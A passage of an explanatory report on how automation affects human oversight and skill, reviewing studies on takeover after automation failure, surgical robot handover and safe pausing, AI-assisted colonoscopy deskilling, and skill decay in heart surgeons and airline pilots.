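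Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. This fits a well-known finding that people remember an answer better if they produced it themselves. A surgeon who chose the last ten cuts would probably know the state of the tissue better than one who watched a robot make them.

*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) comes closer to comparing the two forms of oversight. In its experiment, pilots had to steer, perform a monitoring task and attack targets. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task under partial automation, even though they had more to do.

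Leaving people one decision to make may therefore help them stay alert. But the monitoring was a separate task that the pilots always did by hand, so the result does not show how well they would have taken over the targeting. The fully automated version also acted without any input from the pilots, giving them less control than a surgeon has over a robot they can stop.

### Eighteen experiments combined

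Individual experiments on this question often disagree. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis that statistically combined the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. The tasks came from fields such as process control and aviation, and most participants were students.

The researchers divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They ranked a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or took on later stages. Because the original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings instead, using a measure called Kendall's tau. Leaving aside ties, it is

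τ = (pairs where more automation gave a higher score − pairs where it gave a lower score) ÷ all pairs.

An experiment with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. τ is −1 if the score falls with each increase in automation and +1 if it rises with each increase.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ as automation increases |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
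| Performance after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation improved performance while the system worked but tended to reduce it after the system failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls farther. The name slightly overstates the result, since τ measures how consistently performance fell, not how far. It would be −1 whether performance dropped by 1 per cent or 50 per cent at every step up in automation.

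The evidence on failure is also fairly thin. Five of the nine experiments found worse performance with more automation. The average was statistically significant (p = 0.03) on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in the expected direction, but a two-sided test would give about 0.06, just missing the usual threshold. One of the clearer results came from the experiment by Endsley and Kiris, where τ was −0.84 for both performance after failure and situation awareness.

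The experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues, in which participants controlled a simulated robotic arm, is probably the most like robotic surgery. With more automation, routine performance rose consistently, while workload and situation awareness fell consistently. The meta-analysis gives no result from this experiment for taking over after a complete breakdown, which would have been the most useful figure for surgery.

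### When the machine starts choosing

Performance after a breakdown seemed to decline most when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ for this performance was −0.90, compared with −0.34 overall.

That figure should be treated with caution because only two of the six experiments that crossed the boundary measured performance after a breakdown. Both came from the same Berlin group, which included two of the researchers behind the meta-analysis. One of the two papers, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), compared three automated aids with manual control of a simulated process. While the aids worked, they improved performance on both the main task and a side task, but after a breakdown, people tended to do worse the more the aid had been doing.

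If the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that chooses an action is real, it doesn't match the division between human in the loop and human on the loop. Software that colours the cystic duct on the screen analyses information. A robot that proposes each cut and waits for approval is choosing an action, even though the surgeon is still in the loop. A surgeon who draws the cutting line and lets the robot follow it is on the loop during the cut, but has still chosen where to cut. On this evidence, the surgeon who drew the line might be better prepared to take over than the one who approved the robot's proposals.

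Onnasch and colleagues also questioned the popular advice that a medium degree of automation is best, which Endsley and Kiris's results had supported. They found no level below which automation could increase without worsening people's performance after a failure. Where takeover matters, they recommended that people keep some part in both choosing and carrying out the actions.

### Why the laboratory results may not carry over

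Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can predict performance in complex workplaces from experiments like these. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from their parts, so they prefer to base design principles on what happens in those workplaces. This objection seems fair for an operating theatre because a surgeon, unlike a laboratory participant working alone at a screen, has an anaesthetist who sees the blood pressure fall and an assistant who may spot the bleeding first.

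The evidence is also mixed for the usual explanation, that automation makes takeover worse by reducing awareness. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no relation and two found that it rose. In one of the two Berlin experiments, people did worse after the breakdown but showed no loss of awareness. The researchers also counted several kinds of operator error as signs of poor awareness, so the measure partly overlaps with the performance it is meant to explain.

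The results after a breakdown are also limited because they cover automation that stopped completely, as when a milling robot stalls. They provide little evidence about whether a supervisor would notice a robot smoothly clipping the wrong duct.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) raises a different objection, that the field treats variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. The paper calls this variability an asset without which few of the field's usual solutions would work. An experiment that scores surgeons only on reaction time would miss the value of one who takes four seconds longer but improvises a repair that no protocol covers.

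### A da Vinci console in a driving simulator

Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, studied handovers in a simulated car driven from a da Vinci surgeon's console. The console's hand controls served as the steering wheel and its pedals as the accelerator and brake. The 15 participants were licensed drivers aged 21 to 34. None were surgeons, and they performed no surgical tasks.

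The console suited the experiment because users can see the scene only with their heads inside it. While the car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds, participants kept their heads out and typed a text message on a phone. An alarm then sounded and the car gave up control. In two of the four scenarios, a pedestrian stepped into the road, and the alarm sounded three seconds before the car would reach them. In the other two, the alarm was false and the pedestrian stayed on the pavement. One scenario of each type also had an oncoming car.

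The researchers recorded collisions and the time from the alarm to the first change in the controls. They measured situation awareness with a questionnaire after each scenario.

| | Runs with a collision | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 2.82 seconds | 2.70 seconds |
| Average awareness score | 2.79 | 3.87 |

Takeover time was not significantly related to collisions. Neither was awareness across the whole experiment (p = 0.078), but people with lower awareness scores collided more often in the third and fourth scenarios. Levendovics and colleagues suggest that understanding the situation matters more than perceiving it. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With four separate tests, a standard correction would require p-values below 0.0125, and the two significant results had p-values of 0.019 and 0.033. The questions also changed between scenarios,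 and one asked about the colour of the pedestrian's trousers, which a good driver could ignore.

The takeover times are easier to interpret. With three seconds' warning, a driver who first touched the controls after 2.7 seconds had almost no time left to brake. Practice across the four scenarios did not shorten the delay. Driving experience was not significantly related to takeover time, awareness or collisions, but the participants were young adults, which is not ideal for testing the effect of experience.

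Participants also crashed during false alarms, when nothing was wrong until the car gave up control. Across the experiment, most crashes were into the kerb. A surgical robot that released the instruments as soon as it signalled for help could create an emergency in the same way. It would be safer for the robot to hold still until the surgeon had confirmed control.

As Levendovics and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment can't show that supervising made people perform worse, because no group watched the road throughout. The researchers also distracted the participants on purpose. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, found that drivers of automated cars who do other tasks have worse situation awareness than people driving manually. A surgeon who steps away from the console to dictate notes would resemble the participants in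 the simulator. One who keeps watching the operation should do better, but would usually have no alarm.

### Levels of supervision on two surgical exercises

In *Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks*, Zhou, Cabrera and Wachs (2017) had ten engineering students, rather than surgeons, direct a two-armed robot called Taurus through two standard surgical training exercises: making a straight horizontal incision and moving three rings across a pegboard.

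The robot could work alone, follow spoken commands for whole actions, follow a path the student traced with a motion controller, or make one small movement at a time under keyboard control. On the incision, computer control stayed closest to the target line and kept the steadiest depth, so minimal supervision was enough, but the rings were harder.

| Human's part in moving the rings | Interface | Average time | Average drops per run |
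|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60.6 s | 0.70 |
| Commands each action | Speech | 77.1 s | 0.20 |
| Traces the movements | Hydra controller | 107.9 s | 0.20 |
| | Omega controller | 121.3 s | 0.20 |
| | Leap Motion controller | 360.2 s | 1.30 |
| Commands each small movement | Keyboard | 271.9 s | 0.15 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that closer human involvement improves performance on harder tasks but takes longer. In the table, however, the only clear gain comes from adding spoken commands, which cut drops from 0.70 to 0.20 per run and took just 27 per cent longer. Keyboard control, which involved the human more closely, took more than four times as long as the robot alone, and its 0.15 drops per run did not differ significantly from 0.20.

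The interface also mattered at least as much as the level of supervision. People using the Leap Motion traced the movements just as people using the Hydra and Omega did, but they took about three times as long and dropped far more. Each student used only two of the five interfaces, so about four people used each one.

The experiment did not directly measure takeover performance, because nobody watched the autonomous robot and then stepped in. It compared a human in the loop with no human at all. Its results do suggest that a surgeon could stay in the loop at the level of whole actions, without approving every millimetre of movement.

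### Two seconds from a vessel

A surgical handover involves detecting the problem, understanding it, regaining the instruments and acting. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* distinguishes handovers that the robot requests from those that the surgeon starts. If the robot requests help, it has already detected the problem, but the surgeon still has to understand it. If the surgeon starts the handover, the surgeon must do all four steps, and the robot has to give up control safely and with minimal delay.

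Suppose a cutting tool is 10 mm from a blood vessel and moving straight towards it at 5 mm per second. The time available is

time = distance ÷ speed = 10 mm ÷ 5 mm/s = 2 seconds.

The surgeon first has to see that the tool is heading for the vessel, which is difficult because tools often pass close to vessels during a normal operation. The surgeon then has to decide whether the robot is making a mistake or is about to turn. If it takes 0.8 seconds to notice, 0.6 to decide, 0.3 to press the pedal and 0.2 for the robot to halt, the tool stops after 1.9 seconds, half a millimetre short of the vessel. If the surgeon was looking at another monitor for the first second, the tool stops after 2.9 seconds, having travelled 14.5 mm and gone 4.5 mm beyond the near wall of the vessel.

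These times are hypothetical, but they show how small the margin is. At the same speed, the tool would travel 13.5 mm during a delay of 2.7 seconds, the average for the collision-free runs on the da Vinci console. An attentive surgeon should react faster than a driver who was texting, but the drivers had an alarm to prompt them.

The surgeon can stop the robot with just a foot pedal, so they can often wait before taking over the instruments. But if the tool has already cut a vessel, the bleeding continues after the robot stops. The surgeon then has to put both hands on the controls, work out where each instrument is and what it is holding, and clamp or press on the vessel. If the hand controls no longer match the position of the instruments, lining them up takes more time.

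None of the experiments described here had a surgeon take over from an autonomous robot. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* reported in 2022 that research on automating surgical tasks rarely assessed handovers. It also warned that a surgeon's situation awareness might fall while the robot works, which could worsen the handover.

In a direct test, three groups of surgeons would face the same simulated bleed. When it began, one group would already be operating by teleoperation, one would be approving the robot's proposals, and one would be watching the robot. Researchers would compare how long each group took to control the bleeding and how much blood was lost. Without the teleoperating group, they couldn't tell whether watching made surgeons slower or the bleed was hard to control.

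### Slowing the robot down

Designers can give the surgeon more time by making the robot slower near anything it could damage. If a surgeon needs T seconds to stop the robot, a simple limit is

speed ≤ distance to the vessel ÷ T.

With T set at 4 seconds, the tool could move at up to 2.5 mm per second when it was 10 mm away, but only 0.5 mm per second at 2 mm. Bainbridge argued more broadly that if people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a rate that people can follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

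The speed limit works only if the robot has correctly located the vessel. A robot that misidentified an artery as loose tissue would approach it at full speed, and the surgeon would lose the extra time just when it was needed. A lower speed everywhere avoids this problem but lengthens the operation. Halving the speed turns 20 minutes of watching into 40, which exceeds the half-hour that Bainbridge gave for effective attention.

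Better warnings could also save time without giving the surgeon more to look at. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 people monitored simulated autonomous cars and drones while wearing a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. The vest raised their ratings of their own awareness without increasing their workload. But they also gave higher awareness ratings when they had only the vest, with the screens switched off, than when they had only the screens. People who could not see the scene may have felt well informed because the vest gave them a simple signal. Nobody had to take over, so the experiment doesn't show whether the vest would help people do so faster.

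### Pausing safely

A robot could also stop by itself and wait, and some failure detectors already make robots do this. Bainbridge considered automatic shutdown the obvious answer where it is simple and cheap, but pointed out that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilized instead. Surgery includes both situations. A robot clearing fat from around the gallbladder can usually freeze without harm, but freezing while pulling on an artery may cut off the blood supply, and letting go of a clamped vessel may start a bleed. The designer therefore has to define a safe pause for each step of the operation, including what each instrument should keep holding.

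Bainbridge thought human takeover was not a solution for failures that develop within seconds. The system needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the system. By that standard, a surgeon's veto is not an adequate safeguard for a cut that takes half a second. Either the robot must be able to stop itself or the surgeon must approve the cut before it starts.

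Planned pauses before irreversible steps would give a supervising surgeon time to catch up on the state of the operation, although the surgeon could still restart the robot without looking.

### Adjusting who does what

With adjustable autonomy, the surgeon and the robot divide the work differently as the operation proceeds. The robot might do the routine dissection while the anatomy is clear, and the surgeon might take the controls when inflammation hides the duct. The surgeon would then already be in control when the hard part starts, rather than having to take over during an emergency.

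The timing of the handover signal makes a large difference. Levendovics and colleagues cite driving research in which people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control when there was no immediate hazard. A surgeon at the slow end of that range would have enough time if the robot signals before it reaches the difficult tissue, but would be far too late if the tissue is already bleeding.

With frequent transfers, a surgeon may lose track of which instruments the robot is controlling. The robot may also do all the easy work and leave the surgeon only the hardest parts, with no warm-up. Bainbridge warned that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. One of her suggestions was to give operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Similarly, a surgeon could do part of each dissection by hand, even when the robot could manage it, to get a feel for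 that patient's tissue in case the robot fails later.

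## Colonoscopy without AI after a period of working with it

The best evidence on whether clinicians lose unaided skill by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for precancerous growths. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the "first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling". Later studies from Japan and Norway found no such fall.

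### What the doctor does and what the software does

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then slowly withdraws it while inspecting the lining. Some of the growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the endoscopist removes them. The usual measure of how well endoscopists search is

adenoma detection rate = colonoscopies with at least one adenoma ÷ all colonoscopies.

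In the adenoma detection rate, a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. The rate matters because patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, think this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully and completely the doctor inspects the lining. If so, a falling rate is a warning even when the missed growths are tiny. They also point out that software could raise the rate by marking tiny adenomas without making the inspection more careful. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomized trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer cases or deaths.

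The software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything suspicious, as Rosenbluth describes in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*. The endoscopist steers the tube, decides whether each marked spot is a growth, and removes any growths. This is in-the-loop use and a modest form of automation, because the doctor chooses and carries out every action. If doctors lose skill even under these conditions, keeping a human in the loop is not enough to preserve it.

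### Four Polish clinics

The four clinics introduced the software between 25 November and 14 December 2021, as part of a randomized trial of AI in bowel cancer screening. After that, the system switched on or off automatically depending on the date of the examination, so the same doctors alternated between working with AI and without it.

Budzyń and colleagues looked back at diagnostic colonoscopies from roughly the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI. They left out the first 100 at each clinic after the introduction, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists (16 physicians and three general surgeons) had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

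| | Before AI, unaided | After AI, unaided | After AI, aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| With an adenoma or cancer | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

The unaided adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers then adjusted for the patient's age, sex and alarm symptoms, such as bleeding, and for differences between endoscopists. The odds of finding an adenoma unaided were still 31 per cent lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89).

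The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed (0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after). The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. So there is no sign that they missed more of the most dangerous growths, although the numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

The fall was also uneven, at 12.1 and 8.4 percentage points in the two clinics with the highest starting rates but only about 4 points and 1 point in the other two. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent, a change that could easily be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the large falls could partly be regression to the mean, in which an unusually high score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This could explain why rates fell further at some clinics than at others,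 but it is a less convincing explanation for the overall fall, because the researchers did not choose the clinics for their high rates.

The adjusted analysis gives each endoscopist a separate starting level but assumes that AI changed everyone's odds by the same factor. Because there were only 19 endoscopists and their changes varied so much, the interval is probably too narrow.

### Whether AI caused the fall

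The study had no comparison group of clinics that never introduced AI, so other changes that winter could explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the analysis rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found less. Data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the tube would have helped check this, but the researchers did not have it.

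Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, more often male and more often sedated. Budzyń and colleagues note that more men and more sedation would normally raise the detection rate, although younger patients would lower it. They adjusted for age only by dividing patients into two groups at age 60. They also did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in 35 per cent of cases before AI was introduced and 40 per cent after.

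The missing reasons for colonoscopy could matter a great deal. In the Norwegian trial described below, endoscopists found polyps in about 56 per cent of patients under surveillance for earlier growths or cancer, but in only 30 per cent of patients with symptoms. With a gap of that size, more than a fifth of all the Polish patients would have had to shift from the surveillance group to the symptom group to explain a six-point fall. Such a large hidden shift seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the fall.

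The aided examinations give another reason for doubt. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the same software raised detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms. If it did so in Poland, doctors whose skill was intact would have found adenomas without AI in about

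25.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 21 per cent

of these patients. They actually found them in 22.4 per cent, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for the whole fall.

Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same pattern differently, arguing that the doctors in earlier trials may also have become worse at working without AI, which would make the software look more helpful than it is. If so, the 20 per cent is too high and the calculation above doesn't work. The Polish data cannot show which interpretation is right, because the doctors' exposure to AI and their working conditions changed at almost the same time.

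It is also unclear whether all the unaided patients in the second period were assigned to that group at random, as Margaret Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. The automatic switching would have left doctors little room to choose which patients went without AI. But the four clinics contributed 197, 198, 199 and 201 colonoscopies to the first period, which is surprisingly even if the researchers included every eligible one. If they stopped at about 200 per clinic, the workload may have risen less than the totals suggest.

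Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, adds that the Polish doctors' overall unaided detection rate of 25.7 per cent was low compared with the US target of 35 per cent. The results may therefore not apply to doctors who find more to begin with. Everyone in the study was experienced, so it also provides no evidence about beginners.

### Lost skill or a change of habit

Osmani also doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. The doctors did 648 unaided examinations in the second period, not many fewer than the 795 in the first, which supports his doubt and makes lack of practice a poor explanation. A change in habits or attention would fit better.

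Such a change would still be bad for patients on days without AI, but it might be much easier to reverse than a loss of ability. Marcin Romańczyk, who led the study with Budzyń, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that over-reliance may be part of the cause. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, he also said the team could not tell whether the doctors saw less without AI or examined patients differently. The team did not test whether the decline could be reversed.

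The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, but they measured none of these. The nearest direct measurement comes from Troya and colleagues, who tracked viewers' eyes during colonoscopy videos. The viewers' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was marking polyps. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, writing in the same set of published letters as van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), take this to mean that endoscopists wait for the box to appear instead of searching systematically. But the shorter distance was recorded with the software on, so it doesn't show that the narrower search continues when the software is off.

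Du-Crow and colleagues' experiment on mammograms suggests reduced vigilance instead, because readers detected less when they expected support from the computer. The Polish doctors could see that there were no boxes on the days without AI, so this mechanism would explain the fall only if they kept relying on support they knew was missing.

Van de Sande and colleagues propose a more benign explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the software to spot growths may put more effort into exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about each growth. This is possible, but if the Polish doctors had usefully redirected their attention, one might expect some other measure of quality to improve, and none in the paper clearly did.

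### A Norwegian trial that removed the AI

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. The researchers counted endoscopists as experienced if they had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies. They measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

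| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% of 678 | 39.5% of 651 | 36.3% of 476 |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% of 1,075 | 26.7% of 1,088 | 27.2% of 1,045 |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced endoscopists, who are the better comparison with the Polish ones, the odds ratio was 0.93 (interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval rules out a fall as large as the main Polish estimate of 0.69, but it overlaps the Polish interval between 0.76 and 0.89, so both results are compatible with a modest decline. The studies also used different measures, so a doctor who started missing only very small adenomas would look worse in the Polish study but not in the Norwegian one.

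The experienced Norwegian doctors did not benefit from the AI while they had it. They may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it, in which case their results are weak evidence about doctors who do. The inexperienced group did benefit, but its last phase came on average 17 months after its first. Doctors at that stage would normally improve over such a period, so an unchanged adjusted result (odds ratio 1.03) could mean that they learned more slowly than usual. Three of the seven also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

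Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Deskilling could then be temporary, disappearing some time after the AI does. This would reconcile the results, but nobody has tested it. A test would need to report detection in the first days after removal, because an average over a hundred examinations could hide a brief dip. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both papers, so the difference is not a dispute between rival groups.)

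### Three years in Japan

The Japanese study resembles the Polish one more closely because its doctors kept alternating between examinations with and without AI. For *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues installed AI in half of one centre's examination rooms and followed the results from January 2021 to December 2023. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of endoscopists as 53.

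The researchers divided the endoscopists by their detection rate before AI, using a threshold of 25 per cent, and kept a running score that rises when doctors find adenomas more often than expected. In unaided examinations, the high detectors kept improving and the low detectors stayed about the same. Regression to the mean should have pulled the high detectors down, so their improvement is fairly encouraging. But three years allows plenty of practice, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that this alone may explain why doctors improved.

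*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls it the first robust evidence that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists, but notes that it covered a single centre and that the team included developers of the software. The editorial also says that the decline in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists. That can't be true of the Polish study as published, in which every endoscopist was highly experienced.

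Henry and East were also concerned that, in the Japanese data, doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it. They suggested that the software's boxes might distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese group reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. The cancers averaged about 20 mm, large enough to see without help, so the group thinks the patients probably differed in some way the matching missed. This dispute is about performance with the software on, but it also shows how a steady adenoma rate could hide a change in what doctors find.

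### Where the evidence stands in 2026

*Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from clinical AI in only one study, the Polish one. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies so far inconsistent. Even so, Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that 77 per cent of US physicians and 70 per cent of nurses in one survey feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

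In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and the other letter writers, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study hypothesis-generating and say the field must now find out whether the effect is genuine. This seems right. Detection did fall, and by enough to matter, but changes in patients and workload remain plausible explanations, and the two studies that followed doctors for longer did not find a decline.

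The original paper recommends randomized crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Clinics that never receive AI would also reveal any change that affects everyone. Such comparisons are feasible on a large scale. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at 42 US veterans' facilities with AI and 97 without it. The study found that AI raised detection at every level of skill. To test for deskilling, researchers would have to switch the software off for some examinations at the facilities with AI and compare the results with those from the facilities without it.

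### What carries over to surgery

Colonoscopy requires finding things on a camera image, so the closest surgical equivalent to AI that detects growths is software that highlights anatomy. A surgeon who had used an overlay for months to find the cystic duct might search the image less thoroughly without it. The tasks still differ, because an endoscopist doesn't know whether there is anything to find and typically errs by overlooking a growth, whereas a surgeon removing a gallbladder knows the duct is there and typically errs by mistaking another structure for it.

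The studies provide no evidence about manual skill, because the endoscopists steered the tube and removed the growths themselves throughout. They also don't show what happens to surgeons who supervise a robot that cuts or sews by itself. A robot that does the whole task may weaken a doctor's skill more than a box on a screen can, but it would do so mainly through lost practice, which the Polish doctors hardly experienced.

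Three of the Polish endoscopists were general surgeons, and their detection rate fell from 21.8 per cent (27 of 124) to 13.5 per cent (10 of 74). These counts are too small to show a decline, as the confidence interval runs from a fall of 18.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.4 (the paper prints the second figure with a minus sign). They also cover only the surgeons' colonoscopies, not their operations.

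Losing unaided skill matters only if someone will need it again. Robert Wachter, a physician quoted by Rosenbluth, compares the loss to forgetting older ways of examining the heart and lungs, which doctors could safely do once they had the stethoscope. Omer Ahmad, who co-wrote the journal's commentary on the Polish study, replies that AI is different because its performance can change over time, so people have to keep supervising it. Ahmad's argument is stronger for surgery, where the surgeon may need the unaided skill immediately, as in the ROBODOC conversions.

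The letter writers recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without AI separately. Tracking seems clearly worthwhile. But the Polish doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI after its introduction, so if AI did cause their decline, regular work without it was not enough to prevent it. Surgeons might need sessions with feedback on what they missed, and a routine measure of unaided performance comparable to the adenoma detection rate.

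## Skill when surgeons and trainees operate less

If surgeons operate less, as the 2021 letter predicts, they will lose much more practice than the Polish endoscopists did. Research on heart surgeons and airline pilots supports part of the assumption that their skill will then fade. Trainees may not acquire the skill in the first place, and surgical robots have already made it harder to learn, even though they don't operate autonomously.

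### Heart surgeons after days away

Hockenberry and Helmchen (2014), in *The Nature of Surgeon Human Capital Depreciation*, tested whether patients are more likely to die when their surgeon has spent longer away from the operating theatre. They used hospital records of 56,315 coronary bypass operations that 188 surgeons performed in Pennsylvania between 2006 and 2010. In a bypass, the surgeon uses a piece of blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to route blood around a diseased section of a heart artery.

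The analysis compared each surgeon's results after longer gaps with their own results after shorter ones. It adjusted for the patient's age and other illnesses, the hospital, and the number of bypasses the surgeon and hospital had done in the past year. On average, only two days had passed since the surgeon's last operation of any kind.

| Patients | Rise in deaths within a day of surgery, per extra day away | Rise in deaths before discharge, per extra day away |
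|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05 points (7.4% more deaths) | 0.07 points (2.5% more) |
| Emergency admissions | 0.11 points (12.5%) | 0.20 points (5.0%) |
| Patients of surgeons doing at least 100 bypasses a year | 0.09 points (17.5%) | 0.17 points (6.8%) |
| Emergency patients of those surgeons | 0.22 points (31.5%) | 0.40 points (11.4%) |

The time since the surgeon's last operation of any kind mattered more than the time since their last bypass, which had no statistically significant effect across all patients. Other operations therefore seem to preserve much of the skill, so a surgeon who hands one kind of operation to a robot and does the rest by hand may keep more of it than one who supervises robots all week.

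Longer gaps also went with slightly cheaper hospital stays, by about 0.6 per cent per day. Hockenberry and Helmchen use this to work out what kind of skill was fading. In their model,

risk of death = p × (1 − r)

expected cost = a + p × r × c,

where p is the chance of a life-threatening complication, r is the share of complications that the surgeon notices and treats successfully, c is the cost of treating one, and a is the fixed cost of the operation. If time away made surgeons less efficient, c would rise and so would the bill. If it made them miss complications, r would fall, and more patients would die while the hospital spent less. For example, if p is 10 per cent and r falls from 75 to 70 per cent, the risk of death rises from 2.5 to 3 per cent, and the hospital pays for fewer rescues.

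The results fit the second pattern, but the inference is indirect because nobody observed the missed complications. Hockenberry and Helmchen acknowledge that the fading skills could also include dexterity or the ability to manage a team. New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) reported two other possible explanations: the rest of the team may be out of practice on the surgeon's first day back, or hospitals may schedule the sickest patients for that day.

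The second explanation looks unlikely. Patients operated on after longer gaps did not have more illnesses on record and were no more likely to have come in with a heart attack. The effect was also larger among emergency patients, whom surgeons have little chance to select. Weekends are harder to rule out because the agency that supplied the records removed the day of the week to protect patients' privacy. The researchers therefore could not separate a surgeon's absence from other differences between weekends and weekdays. An earlier study of bypass surgery in Taiwan, which Hockenberry co-wrote, found that weekends did not explain its similar result.

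The Taiwanese study also suggests that the effect grows more slowly as the gap lengthens. Compared with a gap of up to two days since the last bypass, a gap of 3 to 14 days raised mortality by 11 to 14 per cent, and a gap of more than 15 days raised it by 22 per cent. If the Pennsylvania figure of 2.5 per cent per day added up, 15 days would raise mortality by about 37 per cent. The two studies measured gaps differently, so the comparison is rough. A few operations may restore nearly all the skill a surgeon loses over a long weekend. We can't multiply the daily figure by 365 to predict the effect of a year of supervising.

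### What airline pilots could still do by hand

Airline pilots are a closer match for surgeons who supervise automation because they work regularly but leave much of the task to a machine. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator at a NASA research centre. The pilots had nearly 18,000 flying hours on average.

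The researchers removed different kinds of automation in turn. To test hand-flying, they switched off the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to move the controls. They took away the computer that follows the route, so the pilots had to navigate with radio beacons. They also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made instruments fail.

| Skill | Test | Serious errors |
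|---|---|---|
| Hand-flying on arrival | Staying on course | 1 of 48 |
| | Keeping the assigned altitude | 5 of 48 |
| Navigating | Identifying where to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| | Turning to the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| | Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Handling a failed instrument | Faulty altimeter: keeping the assigned altitude | 12 of 16 |
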